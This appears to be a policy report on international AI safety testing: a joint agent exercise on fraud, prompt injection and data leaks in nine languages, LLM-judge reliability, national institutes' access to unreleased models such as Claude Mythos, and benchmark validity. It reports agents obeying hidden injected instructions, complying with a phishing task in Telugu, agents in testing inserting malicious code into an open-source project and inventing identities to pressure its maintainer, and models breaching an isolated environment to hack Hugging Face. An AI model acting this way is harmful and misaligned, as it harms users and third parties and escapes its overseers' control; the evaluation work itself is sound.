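The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they couldn't send real money or emails.

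In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. This is known as prompt injection. In the remaining 25, the request was harmless but vague or risky. One asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

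Human graders passed an average of 46 per cent of runs by the larger, closed-weight model, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent across languages. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35. Each language's figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so its margin of error is up to 8 points either way. The larger model did best in English, but the smaller one did better in French (35 per cent) than in English (24 per cent).

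An agent could fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents were unable to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

Incompetence can also make an agent look safer than it is. The smaller model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi results thinks the model was worse at following those instructions, and expects it to become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves. In Telugu, the larger model completed only part of the harmful task in 36 per cent of fraud tests, compared with 14 per cent in English. A ministry that gets a good safety score in its own language should check that the agent can also do harmless work in that language.

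Some failures were unrelated to competence. Kenya's institute wrote a task in which the agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing the PIN of a mobile money account. Both agents refused the task in English but complied in Telugu.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand, and its institute ran the tests with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also records. They gave two open-weight models 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting did. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, barely improved success, and making more than five attempts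 per task did little to reduce the uncertainty. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened the performance of only one model. The report's detailed results and its summary disagree about which one.

The test environment caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as a missing file or a server error, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error made four out of ten attempts fail. Stronger models might have worked around such faults, so the scores may understate what the tested models could do.

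### Grading in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Two further models judged the fraud and leakage runs. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of runs and the smaller one on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. In English, for example, the larger judge disagreed on 12 per cent of fraud runs and 20 per cent of leakage runs. In Kiswahili it disagreed on 30 and 45 per cent. (These figures come from the national teams' own sections, which don't always match the main text.)

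Poor command of the language explains part of this. The smaller judge's developer lists English as the model's only supported language. In another of Kenya's tasks, an agent posed as a salesperson and gave a customer instructions for making a payment by phone. The human graders counted this as harmful in both English and Telugu, but the smaller judge failed the agent in English and passed it in Telugu.

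The agents also produced runs that were hard for anyone to grade. In the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the smaller judge disagreed with the Kenyan graders on 22 per cent of the stronger agent's runs and 53 per cent of the weaker agent's. The weaker agent often switched into English, or asked for more information when it should have refused. Translation also broke some tools. The Telugu tasks had names in Telugu script, and an agent sometimes converted them back to English letters, so the tool found no match. Even a judge fluent in Telugu would have had to decide whether a run that failed halfway was safe.

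Human grades are also uncertain, because each language had few graders and they sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm. Before grading began, the members had not settled questions such as whether it is acceptable for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

The ranking of the languages is also uncertain. Australia's section on Mandarin gives rates of up to 65 per cent, higher than for any of the three languages named as worst. The Australian team seems to have included runs that the human graders considered impossible to judge, which the main analysis leaves out. The results are also hard to compare with those of the second exercise. This time the organisers left the judges' verdicts off the graders' sheets, so some of the increase in disagreement may reflect more independent grading.

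A judge can also fail in English, in a way that is easy to miss. The rates Japan's team published imply that human graders passed 88 of the stronger agent's 156 English runs and that one of the judges passed the same number. The table shows where those passes came from.

| Type of task | Runs | Passed by humans | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
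| Harmless but risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge was too lenient with harmful requests and too strict with hidden instructions, and the two errors cancelled out. An institute that checked only the overall pass rate would have thought its judge was perfect. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate rate for each type of task, which these figures strongly support.

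### Authority over design and over infrastructure

Kenyan staff wrote the fraud tasks for the joint testing, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guide. Adan and colleagues use their four-dimension framework to ask whether a country in this position could have done the evaluation by itself.

Power concerns who is in control. Access covers whether a team runs models itself or receives answers from someone else, how long it can use the models and computing, and whether a provider can end the arrangement. Adequacy is whether the resources allow a rigorous test and whether the test fits the place it is meant to inform. Independence is whether the team can choose what to test, run and repeat the test, and publish the results without needing anyone's approval.

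They divide power into two kinds of authority. A team with design authority decides what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. A team with infrastructure authority controls computing, data, funding and access to models. A team can have one kind without the other. The consumer agency with the kettle question, for example, could write every item in its test and still depend on a developer's free credits to run it. Design authority also comes in degrees, since a team that contributes tasks to someone else's test has less of it than the team that sets the rules.

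### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues applied this framework to African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and resolved disagreements through discussion.

| Project | What it examined | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
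|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's multilingual exercise | Harmful requests in Kiswahili | External | External | None |
| Network's agent exercise | Fraud and leaks | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study | Medical models' knowledge of African herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study | Ultrasound scans from five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
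| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness, six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task, 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three translated tests, 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| Qhala critique | OpenAI's medical benchmark | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | AI in African universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |
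| InkubaLM | A small South African language model | African | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets, five languages | African | African | High |

Where outsiders held both kinds of authority, African participants mostly supplied material or labour. Hospitals in five countries gave the Barcelona team scans of 120 patients, and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but all the analysis took place in Spain. The analysis needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of hardware doesn't explain why the hospitals took no part in it.

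Control over a benchmark's design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. AfroBench used credits from Google and OpenAI, and IrokoBench relied on five separate short-term sources of support. Uhura tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their public interfaces, partly with free credits from OpenAI. All three teams published their results, but none had secured the means to test the next generation of models. Uhura also had OpenAI co-authors, so its design may have been less African-led than the table suggests.

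Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti reached a high level. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to rent powerful processors for about 20 hours. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti collected more than 115,000 tweets with volunteers' help and made do with their own computers and some paid cloud services.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without it could hardly have scored high. The cases also show that no team got around this problem by controlling the design.

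Even that depends on how they coded three projects. Under their stated rule, a charity's grant counts as infrastructure under the team's own control, and a company's credits count as partial control. They applied this rule to InkubaLM, which ran on Microsoft's credits, but coded Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as wholly external, perhaps because these also needed access to the companies' own models. If those three had counted as partial too, no project that ran models would be left with design authority alone. There are so few cases that this one change could remove the evidence for the main finding.

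The two successes, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, also had an easier job than a government that wants to examine a foreign frontier model. Sunbird trained the speech systems it tested, and SAfriSenti adapted existing models that it could run itself. No project in the sample reports access to a closed model's internals or to a closed model before release. The two projects show that independent evaluation can be cheap when a team can run the model itself, but they are not precedents for testing OpenAI's latest model.

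### Who did what in the joint exercises

To check whether African institutions lacked authority only because they lacked money, Adan and colleagues coded the role of every Network member in the three joint exercises. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Seven of the records are empty because the pilot's report lists only its three leaders.

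Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three exercises, and the United States and Japan each led and ran models in one. Australia never led but ran models in both later exercises. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office each ran models in one. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs of the tested models in any exercise.

Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In the second, its staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In the third, they also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, built the tools for them, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Both papers list them as co-authors. But Singapore ran their tasks and set the scoring, and Kenya has no documented right to rerun the evaluation.

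Canada is rich and hosted the Vancouver meeting where the Network presented the agent results, but its role was much like Kenya's. Its staff translated, graded and wrote about Cantonese and Farsi, and later Telugu. This is good evidence that national income doesn't fully explain who runs the tests. The Canadian team did run one model that the coding leaves out, a small safety filter called Granite Guardian. The filter flagged 99 per cent of the Telugu fraud prompts as harmful, but the team doesn't report how often it flagged harmless requests.

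Public documents are a weak basis for judging such roles. They can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, or were content to specialise. An exercise's report may also describe its leaders' work more fully than other participants' work. Official accounts differ even on who led the third exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader alongside Singapore and the UK, whereas the exercise's own report says Singapore and the UK led the two strands. The African and international findings aren't fully separate evidence, because two of the exercises appear in both.

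Adan and colleagues also observe that automated grading worked worst in the languages of participants with the least control over it, though they don't claim that one caused the other. Kiswahili fits this pattern, but Hindi fits less well because Singapore, the most powerful participant, was responsible for it. India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, is not a member of the Network.

### Dependence or division of labour

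There is a good case for letting one institute run the tests while others provide tasks and grading. The pilot showed how easily three competent teams can get different scores from the same model. If ten institutes had each tested their own language with their own software, nobody could have told whether a low score in Kiswahili came from the model or from Kenya's settings. Native speakers who can recognise a bad answer in Telugu are also much harder to find than computing time. Under this arrangement, Kenya's ten tasks were run on two models in nine languages, which would have been a large project for Kenya alone.

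But the pilot is also the best argument against leaving everything to one institute. Singapore's program misread some of the model's answers, and the error was discovered only because two other teams had run the same test. A member that receives finished transcripts can catch a bad grade but is less likely to notice that a length limit cut the model off. Australia and Japan repeated part of the second exercise on their own systems, and tests in every language would benefit from a similar check.

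Adan and colleagues propose that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its metrics and scoring. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep the datasets and tools they helped build. They recommend that governments and international bodies provide several years of funding for permanent institutions with their own computing.

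Direct access is the cheapest of these, at least for open-weight models. Singapore has published the prompts and metrics from the second exercise in its free Moonshot software. If a full set of 699 prompts drew answers of about 1,000 tokens each, a repeat would use 0.7 million tokens per model. That would cost about USD 10 even at the USD 15 per million tokens assumed earlier for closed models. Having people grade the answers costs more, but Kenya's staff did that anyway. A lack of staff who can program may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computers, and outsiders can help with programming. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including a university institute and a national science agency's data group.

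Leading a strand takes far more work. The leaders had to choose the tasks, write the grading guides and coordinate eight other members. Nine separate strands would leave too few experts for each and bring back some of the pilot's inconsistency, so members would probably have to take turns leading. In return, the country in charge would decide what counts as harm. The Kenyan graders found that even the stronger agent would share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking, and they called for models to respect regional norms on privacy. If they had led the strand, they could have built those norms into the scoring from the start.

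Multi-year funding would address a weakness shared by all twelve African projects, which ran on money, credits or access that would run out. Testing has to continue because results for last year's models are of little use to a ministry choosing among this year's. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, as far as public records show, no dedicated computing. Funding alone would not be enough, because testing closed models also requires the developer's continued consent. None of the access programmes that the African teams used renews automatically, so researchers have to reapply to companies whose products they may have criticised.

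Relying on another government carries a similar risk. The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the third exercise, and NIST says its centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. A small member can protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping its own copies of the prompts, the grading guide and an open-weight model, so it can keep testing in its own language if the leading institutes move to other work.

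## National institutes and their access to unreleased models

The joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could download or rent. The models that worry governments most are newer, and for weeks or months only their developers and a few chosen partners can use them. A government's early access has depended on the developers and, increasingly, on the US government.

### Eight institutes compared

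AISI, the British institute, is the best funded of the national institutes. It receives GBP 66 million a year, has priority access to computing and pays better than the rest of the civil service, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The table compares it with seven others. Most of the other figures date from an institute's founding, so they indicate its scale but not its current spending.

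| Country | Announced funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | GBP 66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff |
| Canada | CAD 50 million over five years | No figure known |
| Australia | AUD 29.9 million at its founding | No figure known |
| Singapore | SGD 50 million for the university centre that hosts it | No figure known |
| South Korea | Part of a state research institute's budget | About 30 planned at launch |
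| Japan | Part of a state technology agency's budget | About 30 in late 2025 |
| India | A share of INR 20.46 crore | No figure known |
| Kenya | No figure known | No figure known |

Canada's funding is CAD 10 million a year, about a twelfth of what Britain spends. India's figure, roughly USD 2.5 million, covers all of its national AI programme's work on safe and trusted AI. Staff numbers are even harder to compare. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes an office in the industry department that handles policy and international work, while researchers at the country's three national AI institutes do much of the science. A count of the office's employees would leave out most of those researchers.

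None of the eight can force a foreign developer to hand over a model. AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that only new legislation could change this. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including all eight countries, and found no binding duty outside the European Union for developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample also lacks the power to act on its findings.

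The same study covers four areas of the wider legal framework: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions are in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions concern a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities can seldom intervene before someone has caused harm.

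Voluntary access has still produced results. An article by a Google policy fellow at CEPA, an American think tank, reports that AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. None of the other seven institutes has a comparable public record of testing frontier models before release.

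### Claude Mythos and the governments left out

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic listed twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. American government agencies had the model too. Outside the United States, only AISI received it to judge its safety.

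The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results within a week, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The team began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

The team then tried a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because there were only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos's success rate is wide, from about 11 to 60 per cent, but even one success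 shows that the model can take over the simulated network.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI couldn't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the test didn't measure much of its skill with industrial ones. The CEPA article describes the same evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, which goes well beyond AISI's findings. Governments without access to the model couldn't check for themselves how serious the danger was.

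The findings were also soon out of date. By mid-May AISI had tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that test before.

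European governments had little information about Mythos in April apart from AISI's report. Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about the model and found that only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had been in contact with Anthropic. According to heise online's *Anthropic*, that contact had not gone beyond discussions. On 21 April the head of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, called for all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse (Reuters, *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). These two aims conflict somewhat, because every additional user is another possible source of a leak.

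Britain's position drew diplomatic attention. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), technology secretary Liz Kendall says many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work and names France, Germany and Canada as partners.

Access to Anthropic's Mythos model widened at the start of June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was to join Project Glasswing. The next day Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Canada gained access through its national cybersecurity centre, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*.

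These newcomers joined a programme for repairing software rather than evaluating a model. A cybersecurity agency that scans its own systems learns which flaws it has to fix, but not necessarily how much the model would help an attacker, and it doesn't have to publish anything. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Countries outside the programme also benefited whenever a partner repaired software that they used, but they couldn't examine their own systems in the same way.

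### Germany founds an institute

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute modelled on the British one. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, wanted it to test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Germany had endorsed the idea of such institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so Mythos probably sped up the decision more than it inspired it. Bitkom, the country's digital trade association, used Mythos to argue for the institute in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), citing it as proof that the government does not know in enough detail what frontier models can do.

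The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August as a "virtual" body, using staff from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The government has not said how many people it will employ or what it will cost. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that both responsible ministries did not answer a question about this. Bitkom wants at least EUR 100 million for the first two years and at least EUR 75 million a year after that. The EUR 75 million is close to AISI's budget, but the initial funding averages EUR 50 million a year, about two thirds as much, while the new institute would be hiring and buying equipment.

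The German government has not settled what its AI security institute should study. The council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, while the digital ministry has promised a wider remit in a second phase. Bitkom favours a narrow focus on frontier threats to national security. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover privacy, employment, health care and public services as well. It is also unclear which models the institute would cover. Pralle and colleagues would include specialised systems if they are dangerous enough, such as models trained on genomes that could help somebody design a pathogen.

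The institute's legal form affects how much it can pay staff. Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, an agency that funds risky inventions. A special law lets SPRIND pay more than the civil service when it has compelling reasons, and carry 30 per cent of its annual allocation into later years. Becoming a company would not by itself give the institute either freedom, so parliament would have to pass similar rules. In July the government said it could not yet give details of the permanent structure.

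The hardest question is what happens when the institute finds something dangerous. The government has said the institute will not be a regulator, but both agencies that supply its staff have enforcement powers. A developer might fear that the Federal Network Agency would use information from a voluntary test to ask the European Commission to act against it. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the two agencies, not confidential details about particular developers. Wählisch, by contrast, worries that without a formal route from a finding to a decision, the institute could do impressive research that has no effect.

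Both concerns are reasonable, and a rule agreed in advance could address much of both. The government could publish a short list of findings that the institute must report to a regulator, such as a model giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, and promise to keep everything else confidential. Developers would then know the terms before agreeing to a test. Some might still refuse, but an institute that could never report a severe danger would do little to protect the public.

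Germany also has to make sure its tests are safe. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. It discovered and disclosed the problem itself and set out to change its practices, but a new institute with less experience might not notice such a problem as soon.

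### How secure voluntary access is

AISI's agreements with developers worked well while the American government approved of them. Washington's control grew over the summer. At the beginning of June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let American agencies test new models for 30 days before release (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). Later that month, the government issued the licensing order that led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models. When it partly lifted the restriction on 26 June, it allowed only selected American organisations to receive Mythos 5, a successor to the preview (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026).

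Two people told CNBC that in July the White House took over decisions about which organisations could use the most capable models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the government called participation voluntary but that CNBC's sources disagreed.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Kelly (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

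The White House then reversed course. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the Telegraph's report, on 11 October, that developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access was restored, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and AISI had gone without at least one model before the first appeared. The interruption was short by diplomatic standards but longer than the week or so that outside evaluators sometimes get for a whole test.

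A voluntary agreement offers Chile or Kenya very little security if Britain, the closest ally of the United States and the country with the best-funded institute, can lose access in this way. Even a developer that wants to keep its promise may be unable to, because its government can overrule it. The reversal does suggest that Washington sees some value in British testing. An institute that finds flaws developers want to fix is more likely to regain access than one that only asks to be informed.

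Voluntary access may also affect what an institute is willing to say. Wählisch points out that an evaluator who criticises a company too harshly may not be invited again. Companies can also mention a government test in their own reports without disclosing what it found or whether the evaluators were satisfied with the company's response. An agreement that lets the institute publish a summary, after the developer has had time to fix dangerous flaws, would reduce both problems.

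### What law and purchasing can secure

The European Union has gone furthest towards a right of access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

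These powers are much stronger than a voluntary agreement, but they are tied to the European market. The Commission can do little about a model that its developer keeps out of Europe, and Mythos Preview was not on general sale anywhere. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. It is open to dispute how far this exemption covers a model that a company uses only internally. The powers belong to the Commission, so Germany's institute can't use them to examine a model for its own national security purposes.

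Countries outside the European Union may benefit indirectly, though writers disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply extra documents in Europe, in which case Kenya would gain nothing from European enforcement. They also cite Iradukunda's reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. A flaw fixed for Europe would then be fixed in Kenya too. Both may be right about different rules, since developers could vary a new refusal policy between markets more cheaply than a change in training.

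A government can also make testing a condition of market entry or of a public contract. A health service that buys a chatbot could insist on testing each new version before it replaces the old one. This secures access to the product for as long as the developer wants the contract. It doesn't help with a model that the developer isn't selling, and an American order can override the requirement. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign customers had no contractual remedy when their models disappeared in June. A larger customer might negotiate compensation, but its evaluators would still be unable to find out what the missing model could do.

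Some strategists hope that countries can strengthen their bargaining position by using supply bottlenecks they control. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that a country can use such a bottleneck only if it can endure American retaliation, and that few could. The essay also mentions reports that the US treasury secretary announced on a visit to Japan that selected Japanese banks would receive Mythos. The US government was already using access as a diplomatic tool, so starting a contest over it is risky for a smaller country.

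### Borrowed access and open weights

A country without access can work with an institute that has it. In 2024 Canada and the United Kingdom agreed to share testing expertise and exchange staff. Under the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, AISI also shares its priority access to a British research computer for joint work. This helps a small institute, but the announced terms don't promise access to unreleased models. Canada did get access to Mythos two years later, but through Project Glasswing.

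The usefulness of a partner's results also depends on how much detail comes with them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for pre-release model testing and would show it only to participating companies. If American officials tell an ally that a model passed, the ally won't know which tasks the test included or how well the model had to do. Pralle and colleagues warn that Germany will depend substantially on what foreign institutes choose to share until it has built up its own capacity. Secondments may be the most valuable part of such a partnership because German or Canadian staff who have helped run British tests can judge a short summary far better than colleagues who have not.

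A country can test open-weight models without a partner or permission, but these models are less capable than the best closed ones. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times.

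The earlier Mythos test gives a rough idea of the delay. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 managed in April. If the two tests used comparable settings, a country that relied on open-weight models in July was testing roughly the level of skill available to Anthropic's paying customers in the spring. It would have learnt too late what the newest closed models could do, but it would have found out what attackers anywhere could now obtain without permission, which is at least as urgent for a national cybersecurity agency.

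The supply of strong open-weight models may not last. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives the example of Meta, which kept its Muse Spark model closed partly because it had crossed internal safety thresholds. Alibaba, a Chinese company, also kept its latest two Qwen models closed. Downloaded models can also contain hidden backdoors that no known test reliably detects. The American government's pre-release review applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). National institutes therefore have good reason to prepare to test new open-weight models within days of their release, when the American government may have no results to share.

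### What outsiders still miss

Even an evaluator with privileged access depends on what the company shows it. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of goals that nobody intended. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the claim in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed as a best guess. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than that the safeguards were good.

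METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry that relied on the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. The omissions may have been justified, since details of a monitoring gap could help someone exploit it, but they mean that public reports are least complete on the subjects outside evaluators most need to know about.

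Some models may never reach an outside evaluator. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones and had found the unreleased models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were reportedly debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders can't check how much more powerful the unreleased models are because the evidence comes from inside the companies.

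Most agreements with national institutes provide for testing before release. If a company never releases its strongest model, the institute may never test it, even though the company's own staff and software agents use it every day. A model kept internal can still harm people outside the company. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's most capable models were being tested in what the company believed was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models did what they had been told to do and that people had failed to isolate them properly, so they reject the common description of the models as having "gone rogue". An institute that tested only finished products would have had no reason to examine that environment beforehand.

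Agreements could instead let evaluators test the most capable model a company uses internally, at fixed intervals of perhaps three months. Evaluators would also need to inspect how the company contains and monitors the model. No middle power can insist on this by itself, and American developers are unlikely to offer it to twenty governments.

### One institute or many

That reluctance is part of the case against more national testing. According to the CEPA article, competing standards could leave companies facing overlapping and confusing requirements. The article also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led forum to set standards and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. The companies have an obvious interest in dealing with fewer evaluators, but working with many would be a real burden. If ten institutes tested a model one after another,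 each taking the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests, they would delay its launch by 200 business days, or more than nine months. Testing at the same time would avoid that delay, but the developer would have to support ten teams and trust ten sets of security arrangements with a model it considered dangerous.

Small countries also have few specialists, so an institute that repeats AISI's hacking tests has fewer people left for work that nobody else will do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly advise AISI itself to rely less on privileged access and do more to support private testing firms, develop shared software and study neglected problems, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents.

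The argument for having several institutes is that any one of them can fail. In September AISI had to wait for access, and the countries that relied on its results could turn only to the developers and to American agencies whose framework is secret. That wait makes it hard to accept the claim Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, made to CEPA that its partnership with the American government is "very robust". AISI can also make mistakes, as its July incident showed, and its priorities are those of the British government. Neither AISI nor the European Commission has much reason to find out whether a model would help someone defraud users of mobile money in Kiswahili.

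The two sides are partly talking about different things, conflicting rules and repeated measurements. Conflicting rules are expensive because a developer may have to change its product or paperwork for each country. Repeated measurements cost much less, especially if the developer sets up one secure environment and lets several institutes send in their own questions. Institutes could agree on common security rules and a common testing period, leave the most dangerous biological tests to the one or two teams qualified to run them, and publish their results separately. Germany would still need the developer's permission to take part, but granting it would cost the developer less.

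## Studies of whether the tests measure what they claim

An institute with access to a model still learns little from a bad test, so some researchers study the tests themselves. Many of the faults they find in public benchmarks could just as easily occur in national ones.

### Faults in 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. Screening with GPT-4o mini reduced the set to 522, and 29 experts then chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored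 answers and what its authors claimed.

Most papers (78 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41 per cent of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 32 per cent of the papers compared results with human performance, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Like most of these papers, the announcement of Singapore's legal test included neither a human baseline nor margins of error.

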